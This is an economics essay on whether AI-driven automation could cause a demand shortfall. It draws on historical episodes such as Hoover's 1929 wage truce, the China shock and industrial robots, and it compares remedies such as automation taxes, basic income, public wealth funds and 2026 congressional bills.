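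Monetary explanations fit these facts better. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz showed that the stock of money fell by about a third as thousands of banks failed. Falling prices made existing debts harder to repay. Ben Bernanke argued in 1983 that the bank failures also cut off borrowers who had no other source of credit. International evidence also supports a monetary explanation, because countries that left the gold standard early, and so could expand their money supply, generally recovered sooner.

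Machines may still have slowed the return to work. By 1937 output had passed its 1929 level, yet roughly one worker in seven was unemployed, counting people on government work programmes as unemployed. The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that technology advanced unusually fast in the 1930s. But in 1944, when machines were better still, unemployment was below 2%, because the government was buying huge quantities of weapons and had called millions of people into the armed forces. Whatever part technology played in the unemployment of the 1930s, it had not made those workers unemployable.

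### Hoover's appeal to hold up wages

During the Depression, business leaders also tried the kind of collective restraint that would solve a demand externality. On 21 November 1929, a few weeks after the stock market crash, President Herbert Hoover met the heads of 23 large companies, including General Motors, US Steel and General Electric. They promised not to start cutting wages, partly to maintain what the White House called the country's "consuming power". Union leaders agreed not to demand raises. Two weeks later Hoover made the same appeal to more than 400 business leaders.

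Rose points out in *Hoover's Truce* (2010) that each company had a reason to leave it to the others to keep the promise. Hoover relied on publicity to enforce it. Newspapers followed the companies closely, and he pressured employers who considered cuts.

The best-known companies did wait to cut wages. Rose found the dates of the first wage cuts at 13 of the 23, and only one of them cut wages before October 1931. In the recession a decade earlier, most of those with known dates had cut within about 14 months of its start, but this time they took about 26. On average, the firms at the November meeting waited almost three months longer than other large firms. Even this difference is doubtful, because it shrinks by more than half when Rose leaves out four firms that cut very early, and the industries that sent more representatives to the larger meeting did not cut later than others. But because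 Rose's method compares firms with each other, it would miss any delay that Hoover caused at all of them.

The promise also failed to preserve the buying power it was meant to protect, because employers applied it only to hourly pay and openly cut hours and jobs. By late 1931 an hour's pay in manufacturing bought over 10% more than in 1929, because prices had fallen, but the total hours worked had dropped by over 40%. Workers' combined pay therefore bought only about two-thirds as much as before (1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66).

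In *What – or Who – Started the Great Depression?* (2009), Lee Ohanian argues that Hoover's policy of fixed wages made the Depression much worse. In his view, holding wages fixed while prices fell made each hour of labour more expensive, so firms bought less of it. In his model, Hoover's programme reduces output by about 18% by the end of 1931. He contrasts this with farming, where real wages fell by about a quarter and hours hardly changed.

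That estimate assumes the high wages were permanent. Ohanian reports that output falls by about 4% in two similar models where the rise in wages is temporary. Rose's weak results also make it hard to blame Hoover for most of the wage rigidity. The real cost of labour rose because prices fell, so Ohanian's account also depends on the monetary collapse. He presents his account as an explanation of why that collapse did so much harm.

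The companies may have kept wages steady for their own benefit rather than for the common good. Ohanian argues that they did so because Hoover offered them protection from unions. In his model, a firm gains from keeping this bargain if it would otherwise face at least a 10% chance each year that its workers would organize. Henry Ford, who had also benefited from paying his workers $5 a day, attended the meeting, and his company cut wages in November 1931.

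A similar promise today would have to cover jobs as well as pay, since high wages alone would give firms more reason to automate.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

American unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961, while factories were installing automatic controls and offices were installing their first computers. In March 1964 a committee of academics, activists and writers warned President Lyndon Johnson in a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost unlimited output with little human labour. The committee said the link between jobs and incomes was breaking and proposed a guaranteed income for everyone.

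President Johnson set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), found that productivity growth had risen from about 2% a year before the Second World War to about 3% after it, which the commission considered significant but not revolutionary. The commission argued that technology determined which people lost their jobs, but that weak total spending was the main reason so many had been unemployed.

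By the commission's reasoning, if output per worker grows by 3% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, total spending must grow by about 4.5% a year, after inflation, to keep unemployment from rising. If spending grows by only 3.5%, employment grows by 0.5%, and unemployment rises by about one percentage point each year. Faster automation means that spending must grow faster, and the commission thought governments had a continuous duty to ensure that it did.

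Events supported the diagnosis. Congress cut taxes in 1964, and spending on the Vietnam War and social programmes then rose. By the time the commission reported, unemployment was below 4%, even though machines had kept improving. The government, households with lower tax bills and firms that were investing bought the additional output, and real wages grew with productivity.

Similarly, in the late 1990s productivity growth jumped as the internet spread, while unemployment fell and most workers' pay rose (Bivens and Zipperer 2024, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*). Bivens and Zipperer conclude that other sectors can replace the jobs that technology eliminates as long as policy maintains total spending. But workers in both periods could do many things that computers could not.

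### When a town loses its factories

Chinese imports provide a better-measured case of many jobs disappearing together. They affected American furniture workers much as machines would, by supplying the same goods for less. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local areas in which people both live and work. Areas that made furniture, toys or electronics faced far more Chinese competition than other areas. To separate the effect of this competition from changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries.

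For every additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of an area's working-age population employed in manufacturing fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and average weekly pay fell by about 0.8%. Most of the measurable pay loss was outside manufacturing, where shops and restaurants were losing customers and former factory workers were looking for jobs.

Government benefits replaced little of the lost income. With the same increase in imports, earnings fell by about $550 a year per adult, while benefits rose by about $58 per person. Medical, retirement and disability benefits accounted for more of this rise than unemployment insurance or the programme for workers who had lost jobs to trade.

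Autor, Dorn and Hanson returned to these areas in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) and found that they still had lower employment rates and incomes per person in 2019, although the growth in Chinese competition had levelled off around 2010. Few people had moved away, apart from immigrants and adults under 40. In *Places versus People* (2025), they and two colleagues found that the number of jobs in these areas had eventually recovered, mainly because young people and new immigrants took fairly low-paid work in health care, education, shops and hotels. Few former factory workers moved into these jobs, so, as with the telephone operators, the people who had lost their jobs did not share in the local recovery.

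*The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (2005), by Dan Black, Terra McKinnish and Seth Sanders, measures the damage to neighbouring businesses more directly, using coal counties in four states. During the bust of the 1980s, every ten mining jobs lost eliminated about 3.5 more in local construction, shops and services. The losses spread through the circular flow of income and spending, but they shrank with each round.

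The feedback could be stronger at the national level. When a miner stops buying cars, a dealer in his county loses some income, but most of the lost revenue would have gone to a factory in another state. Coal also had customers all over the country, so the mines' sales hardly depended on what miners spent. In Ford's scenario, by contrast, the dismissed workers are the automating firms' own customers.

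### Industrial robots

The closest local evidence about automation comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They estimated each American area's exposure to industrial robots, which weld, paint and assemble without an operator, from its mix of industries in earlier decades and the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers reduced an area's employment rate by about 0.39 percentage points and its wages by about 0.77%, compared with other areas. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including some in local services that lost customers.

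Areas also trade with one another, so cheaper cars from a plant that uses robots benefit buyers elsewhere. When Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for this, the national effect was about half as large, a fall of 0.2 percentage points in employment and 0.42% in wages. From 1993 to 2007 American firms added about one robot per thousand workers, which by this estimate eliminated about 400,000 jobs.

Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States, but Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that new service jobs there offset the losses in manufacturing. Many German manufacturers kept their existing workers, often in new roles, and hired fewer young people. The effect of robots on total employment therefore depends on how employers and the rest of the economy respond, and the number of jobs lost per robot can differ from the American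 figures.

### Why local losses do not add up to a national total

A study that compares areas measures how much worse one did than another. It does not capture anything that affects all the areas equally, such as a cut in interest rates, and effects that spread from one area to another distort the results.

The table shows a country with two regions of equal size. Region A automates and region B does not. A researcher who sees only the gap between them might assume that B was unaffected and attribute the whole gap to A.

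| | Change in jobs in A | Change in jobs in B | Gap | National loss the researcher infers | True national change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gains from A's cheaper goods | −4% | +1% | 5 points | 2.5% | −1.5% |
| B loses sales to A's residents | −4% | −1% | 3 points | 1.5% | −2.5% |
| As in the first row, but lower interest rates add 1.5% everywhere | −2.5% | +2.5% | 5 points | 2.5% | 0 |

Adding up local losses exaggerates the national loss if other regions gain or a central bank responds, but understates it if the lost spending spreads beyond the region. Researchers therefore need a model to estimate the national loss from local losses, and their results vary. Acemoglu, Autor and three colleagues estimated in 2016 that Chinese competition had reduced US employment by between 2 million and 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011. In a model published in 2019 by Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano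 Dvorkin and Fernando Parro, Chinese competition eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs by 2007, while other industries grew and Americans on average gained slightly from cheaper goods.

Interest rate cuts probably did hide part of the loss. The Federal Reserve cut its rate from 6.5% to 1% between 2001 and 2003, mainly in response to a recession, and a housing boom followed. Kerwin Kofi Charles, Erik Hurst and Matthew Notowidigdo argued in 2016 that construction jobs masked the decline of manufacturing until the boom collapsed. Home buyers had kept total spending up by borrowing, and their debts made the next slump worse.

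### How a shock to most occupations would differ

Jobs disappeared slowly in these cases compared with what people fear from AI. The next table shows roughly what share of all jobs in the country disappeared each year. The figure for spinning assumes that about half of the British population worked.

| | Period | Jobs lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| British hand spinning | 1770–1830 | 0.3% |
| American farm work | 1940–1970 | 0.3% |
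| American jobs lost to Chinese imports | 1999–2011 | 0.15% |
| American jobs lost to industrial robots | 1993–2007 | 0.02% |
| Half of all jobs, over 30 years | hypothetical | 1.7% |
| Half of all jobs, over 10 years | hypothetical | 5% |

Even if half of all jobs disappeared over 30 years, the loss would be more than five times as fast as the decline of farm work after 1940. In the American cases, the generation that was starting work could fill the new jobs while many older people stayed in their existing work as they aged. A ten-year shock would leave no time for this generational change.

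Past shocks also left many people's incomes intact. The spinning mills sold to foreigners, tractor makers could rely on growing cities, and towns that lost their factories received benefits partly funded by taxpayers elsewhere. If most occupations lost income together, few wage earners could make up the lost spending, so owners, investing firms or the government would have to do it. The 1940s show that a government can buy enough to employ nearly everyone, but not whether it could still do so if machines could also do the new work.

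Schneider and a co-author argue that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent on a similar scale, and that even it left most occupations unaffected for decades. Crafts notes that in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making together still employed only 13% of British workers. There is therefore strong historical evidence that a growing economy can leave particular groups behind for a generation, but hardly any about what happens when those groups are the majority.

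## Who could manage a decline, or prevent it

A single firm has little reason to keep its staff just to support total spending. But owners can influence laws that bind every firm, and some depend on ordinary customers much more than others.

### Owners who need a middle class

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines what owners would want from a government they controlled. In its model, people buy one of each good in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. Each good has one owner, who alone has the technology to mass-produce it. Small workshops can also make any good by an older method that takes more labour.

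Mass production requires skilled staff, such as managers, who cost the same however few customers the firm has, so it is profitable only for goods that many people buy. These skilled staff are also the middle class, who can afford luxuries. When AI can do their work, each owner saves on salaries by replacing them. But the replaced staff can then earn only unskilled wages, so the owners of firms that make luxuries lose their customers.

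Suppose that every good sells for $1, the cost of making it in a workshop, and that mass production costs 50 cents a unit plus the skilled staff. An unskilled wage buys ten goods. Before AI, 60% of people also earn $5 for skilled work, so they buy 15. Skilled staff cost each firm 20 cents for every person in the population. A firm that makes one of the first ten goods sells to everyone and earns a profit of 30 cents per person in the population. A firm that makes one of the next five sells to only 60% of people and earns 10 cents per person.

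The owners can allow AI and give workers nothing, allow AI and tax profits to fund a basic income (a regular payment to everyone), or block AI so that firms keep employing skilled people who keep buying luxuries. Saint-Paul calls this last option "post-Fordism" and compares it to Henry Ford's high wages. The table gives the results per person.

| | AI blocked | AI, no basic income | AI, basic income of $5 |
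|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | $10 or $15 | $10 | $15 |
| Number of goods firms mass-produce | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Profit on a necessity | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.17 |
| Profit on a luxury (11th to 15th good) | $0.10 | $0 | $0.17 |
| Total profit after tax | $3.50 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Total output | 16.5 | 15 | 17.5 |

Owners of necessities do best with AI and no basic income, since everyone buys their goods anyway. Owners of luxuries would have no customers under that policy, so they prefer either a basic income or a ban on AI.

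### How the owners would settle it

Saint-Paul first supposes that one owner sets policy in his own interest. That owner usually allows AI and chooses a basic income just large enough for workers to afford his own product. The owner of the 12th good, for instance, would tax profits at 33% to pay everyone $2. He would earn 33 cents per person, compared with 10 cents if he blocked AI.

This works only if the government can collect enough tax. If it could take no more than half of profits, workers could afford at most 13 goods. The owner of the 15th good would then have no customers if AI were adopted, so he would rather block it.

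The outcome changes if owners compete to pay politicians for the policy they want. The policy that yields the highest total profit then wins. In this example, that is AI without a basic income, because owners of necessities gain enough from it to outbid the others. But if owners expected voters to force a profit tax of more than about 46% once AI arrived, total profit would be higher without AI, and owners would pay to block it.

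Owners as a group never gain from funding a basic income in this model. They pay a dollar for each dollar workers receive, and firms earn only 50 cents of profit before tax when workers spend it. Owners could still prefer a ban on AI if they valued staying in business for its own sake. In the example, each would have to value it at more than 30 cents per person.

### Which of these outcomes is managed decline

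A decline counts as managed only if someone slows it without reversing it. With AI and no basic income, the average worker buys ten goods instead of 13. Everyone still has a job and nothing goes unsold, but output drops from 16.5 to 15 because firms stop mass-producing the last five goods and the owners spend their profits on luxuries from workshops, which use twice as much labour. Nobody is trying to slow this decline, so it is not managed.

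The policy of the 12th good's owner fits the definition better. Workers buy 12 goods instead of 13, and output settles at 16. The owner has no reason to pay workers more, because a larger basic income would raise his taxes without bringing him new customers. Blocking AI would prevent the decline, but it would also give up the extra output AI could produce. A basic income of $5 would turn the decline into growth.

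These results rest on the strong assumptions that only owners have political power, that unskilled jobs survive, and that AI never lowers prices because competitors can't use it. If competition did lower prices, workers could buy more without any payment. To allow for some influence by workers, Saint-Paul suggests supposing that the deciding owner makes a good further up the list, since workers and owners who make luxuries both want larger payments. The economist Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that today's extreme inequality of wealth and political influence will make the harm from AI worse.

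Governments have their own reason to act, because mass layoffs would reduce their tax revenue just as more people needed help. In the US, taxes on individual incomes and payrolls provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

### What each policy changes

A policy can change how much firms automate, how much households spend, or who owns the gains. These policies can be compared using the seven-firm example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, in which AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, dismissed workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half of their income with these firms. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although together they would earn the most if each automated 35%.

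| Policy | Tasks automated | Household spending | Ownership of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | Falls | Present owners |
| Automation tax of 30% of the wage | 35% | Falls less, as more people keep their jobs | Government collects revenue |
| Basic income | 65% | Rises with the payment | No change |
| Profit tax | 65% | Depends on how the government uses it | Government takes a share |
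| Workers or a public fund own half the shares | 64% | Rises with dividends | Workers or the public own half |
| Retraining that lifts recovered pay from 30% to 70% | 68% | Falls less | No change |
| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 50% at the four, 65% at the rest | Falls slightly less | No change |
| Employment subsidy of 5% of the wage | 60% | Falls less | No change |

A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates, so it doesn't affect a firm's decision to automate. A profit tax doesn't affect it either, because a firm that keeps 70% of its profit still earns the most by automating the same share of its tasks as it would without the tax.

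Worker shareholding has a small effect. Workers spend part of their dividends at the firms, so a firm that automates too much loses a little more of its own revenue. Even if workers received all the profits, firms would automate 61%. No firm would voluntarily share its profits for this reason, because only 7 cents of each dollar it shared would return to it as sales.

Retraining makes each layoff less harmful, so firms automate slightly more, and the level of automation that would maximize their combined profits rises from 35% to 55%. If dismissed workers moved to better-paid jobs, each layoff would increase total sales. Firms would then automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this possible but doubt it, given how much displaced workers have lost in the past.

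Agreements among firms have the same weakness as the promises President Hoover obtained in 1929. Suppose four of the seven firms agree to automate only 50% of their tasks. Each gains 0.028 per task (where a wage is 1), compared with 0.016 if nobody cooperates. But the three firms outside the agreement gain 0.046 each, and a member that secretly returned to automating 65% would gain 0.039.

### The automation tax

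Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rank the automation tax first because it is the only one of their six policies that brings automation all the way down to 35%. The right tax equals the sales that each layoff costs other firms. The market loses ℓ and the firm itself bears ℓ/N of this, so the tax is

ℓ(1 − 1/N).

With ℓ at 0.35 and seven firms, the tax is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30, or 30% of the wage for each automated task. For each task it automates, a firm saves 0.70 in costs, pays 0.30 in tax and loses 0.05 in sales. Each firm therefore automates 35% of its tasks, and workers as a group keep 75.5% of their former income instead of 54.5%.

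Owners would have reason to support the tax only if they got the money back. It raises 0.105 per task, more than the 0.061 that firms gain from automating the right amount. If the government instead pays the revenue to dismissed workers, each layoff removes less spending, so the tax can be lower. With these numbers it would settle at about 21% of the wage. Firms would automate 45.5% of their tasks and gain only about half as much from AI as they would without the tax. Workers would keep about 78% of their former income.

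A law requiring employers to pay the same amount in severance would have the same effect in the model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas discuss severance mainly as something workers might bargain for, and conclude that it would narrow the gap but not close it.

They rank policies only by whether each one brings automation down to the level that maximizes the firms' combined profit. They also give a formula for a government that cares about workers' income. With the numbers in this example, a government that valued a worker's dollar half as much as an owner's would ban all automation. This result is a reason to be cautious about the formula, which leaves out what customers gain from lower prices.

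### Why the ranking reverses

If AI is cheap enough and easy enough to fit to every task, firms earn the most together by automating everything, so the tax has nothing to correct. Suppose that AI still costs 30% of the wage but that fitting it to a task costs nothing. A tax of 30% would raise revenue without saving any jobs, because each firm would still gain 0.35 by automating a task. A tax of more than 65% would save jobs but also stop automation that raises the firms' combined profits.

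Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this the post-labour case and recommend a basic income funded by a profit tax. The tax does not prevent excessive automation, but in this case there is none to prevent, and the remaining problem is that workers have lost their income.

In this example, universal automation earns each firm an extra 0.35 per task and leaves workers with 30% of their old income. If the government takes 0.20 of that 0.35 and gives it to the workers, their income rises to 50% of what it was. They spend half of the payment with the firms, so the firms' final gain is 0.25 per task.

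Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that firms gain from the tax too, because their profits depend on household spending. But in this example firms recover only half of the tax this way, so they would be better off without it. As in Saint-Paul's model, owners as a group would not choose to fund their customers' spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a government would have to impose the tax.

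They also claim that even a government that values workers' income would now want full automation. This requires an assumption missing from their basic model, in which a firm can never save more on a task than the wage it used to pay. With the numbers used here, a government that valued workers' income and profits equally would forbid automation even if AI were free. The claim is more reasonable if AI also makes goods much cheaper or better.

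### Objections to the automation tax

A tax office would have to know how many tasks each firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that it could use payrolls, records of AI purchases and compulsory reports. That might work for a bank that closes its call centre, but a new company that uses AI from the start has no dismissed workers to count. If the tax fell only on established firms, new ones would have an advantage and could take business from them.

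The right rate is also uncertain. If workers spent 90% of their income with these firms instead of half, the tax should be 54% of the wage rather than 30%. But in this example, even a large error would do less harm than no tax. If the government charged 54% when the right rate was 30%, firms would automate 11% of their tasks, which is closer to the ideal 35% than the 65% they would automate without a tax.

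If only one country taxed automation, the work might move abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination, or border charges like those some governments use for carbon emissions. A border charge is easier to apply to steel than to software that a foreign company runs on its own computers.

They treat basic income as a constant addition to spending and say that their result doesn't cover every form of it. They also find that basic income could increase automation by attracting more firms to the market. But their basic model assumes that all output is sold, so it leaves out any benefit from preventing idle factories. If the aim is to stop a slump, the size of the payment matters more than its effect on any one firm's decision to automate.

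Perhaps the most serious objection to taxing automation is that it gives up output. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, automation raises output from 100 to 110 and workers' consumption from 60 to 63 if the central bank keeps everyone employed. A tax that prevented this automation would leave output at 100 and workers' consumption at 60. Such a tax makes more sense when interest rates are already near zero and politicians will not replace lost spending in another way.

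### Supporting wages or sharing ownership

Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies, in which the government pays part of each firm's wage bill by taxing owners. Cutting taxes on labour would have the same effect. When workers' share of income falls from 60% to 57% in their model, a subsidy of 5% restores it to 60%, because 57 ÷ 0.95 = 60. The subsidy raises spending, and it limits inflation by lowering firms' labour costs.

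The effect on investment depends on the state of the economy. If everyone already has a job, the central bank raises interest rates to offset the extra spending, and firms invest less. In a slump, higher sales encourage them to invest more.

Fornaro and Wolf assume that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. In the seven-firm example, a subsidy of 30% of the wage would reduce automation to 35%, as the tax does, but it would cost the government money instead of raising it. Subsidies would also do little once nearly all jobs were gone, because hardly any wages would be left to subsidize.

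Governments could reasonably start with existing taxes. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%. Narrowing that gap would reduce firms' incentive to automate without requiring anyone to count automated tasks.

Imas prefers a public wealth fund that owns shares in companies and pays dividends to every citizen. People could not sell their stakes, so nobody could lose them through a bad decision or a scam. He argues that the fund would sustain spending and would not discourage innovation the way a tax on AI companies might. It would also give families something to save, which would help if the problem were a shortage of capital, as in *Robots Are Us*.

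Such a fund would have to be enormous. In Imas's numerical example, wages provide only 5% of income after automation. To keep output at 100, people who spend 90 cents of each extra dollar would have to receive about 57% of national income. Dividends would have to supply the other 52 percentage points, or about 55% of what owners earn. The working fund he cites, the Alaska Permanent Fund, has paid each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year in most recent years.

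Alaska built its fund from oil revenue. A government without such a windfall would have to tax, borrow or require companies to hand over shares, and investors might object to this as much as to a profit tax. Buying shares early, before automation raised their price, would cost the government less. Imas expects political pressure to produce a wealth fund, more social insurance or shorter working weeks before output falls, though he describes this partly as a hope.

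### What emergency payments did in 2020 and 2021

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether a government can sustain consumer spending when millions of people suddenly lose their wages. In March and April 2020, American employers cut about 22 million jobs, and unemployment reached nearly 15%. Congress sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of the unemployed people who qualified for regular benefits could receive more than they had earned at work.

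As a result, Americans' combined after-tax income rose about 6% in 2020, after inflation. Consumer spending fell by nearly a fifth between February and April, mainly because businesses had closed and people feared infection. By March 2021, after two more rounds of payments, spending had passed its February 2020 level, although employers still had about 8 million fewer jobs than before the pandemic.

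Bank records give more direct evidence that the payments affected spending. Researchers at the JPMorgan Chase Institute found that unemployed people who received the enlarged benefits spent about 10% more than before they lost their jobs. People who had to wait for benefits cut their spending by about 20%.

In the summer of 2021, about half the states ended the extra benefits early. Kyle Coombs and colleagues compared unemployed people in those states with similar people elsewhere. Average benefits fell by $278 a week, earnings rose by only $14, and spending fell by $145.

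This is strong evidence that payments can replace lost wages as a source of spending for a year or more. It is weaker evidence about permanent job losses, because most employers eventually rehired. The government borrowed most of the roughly $5 trillion it spent on pandemic relief, and inflation reached 9% in June 2022. Payments after mass automation might cause less inflation, because automated factories could produce more when sales rose, whereas the pandemic limited production.

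A ten-point fall in the labour share would move roughly $3 trillion a year away from American workers. Replacing all of it for two years would cost more than all pandemic relief, and the payments would have to continue after that with no end date.

### Proposals by late 2026

No large economy has adopted an automation tax like the one in the model. In 2017 South Korea moved to reduce a tax break for firms that invest in automation, a change newspapers called the world's first robot tax. That year, the European Parliament voted down a proposal to tax robots and use the money to support displaced workers.

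In the United States, a bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026 comes closer. It would tax large AI companies based on their AI revenue or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher. Tokens are the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure use. The money would fund public jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care, and the tax rate would rise with unemployment, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

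The tax would make AI more expensive for most uses, whether or not it replaced anyone. A hospital that used a chatbot to help its nurses would bear part of the cost, as would a firm that used one to replace its clerks. The tax would therefore be easier to collect than one on each automated task, but less precise. The public jobs would support spending directly. The link to unemployment would increase funding in a slump without a new vote, but it would also make AI most expensive when the economy was weakest.

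Two Senate bills focus on income support. Mark Kelly's would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to Bramwell's *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Ron Wyden's would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and create an allowance for jobseekers who do not qualify for them, such as gig workers. It would also pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after losing work to AI, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Wyden has separately proposed taxing data centres to help fund support for workers.

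Many of the other recent bills in Congress focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Training helps if people can move into work that machines do badly, but it would not restore wages if AI could soon do the new jobs too.

Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that under Wyden's bill people could receive benefits for 52 weeks, instead of the usual 26, once unemployment reached 8.5%. Unemployment might never reach 8.5% if most displaced people quickly took worse jobs, and longer benefits would not help a programmer who had already found care work at half her old salary.
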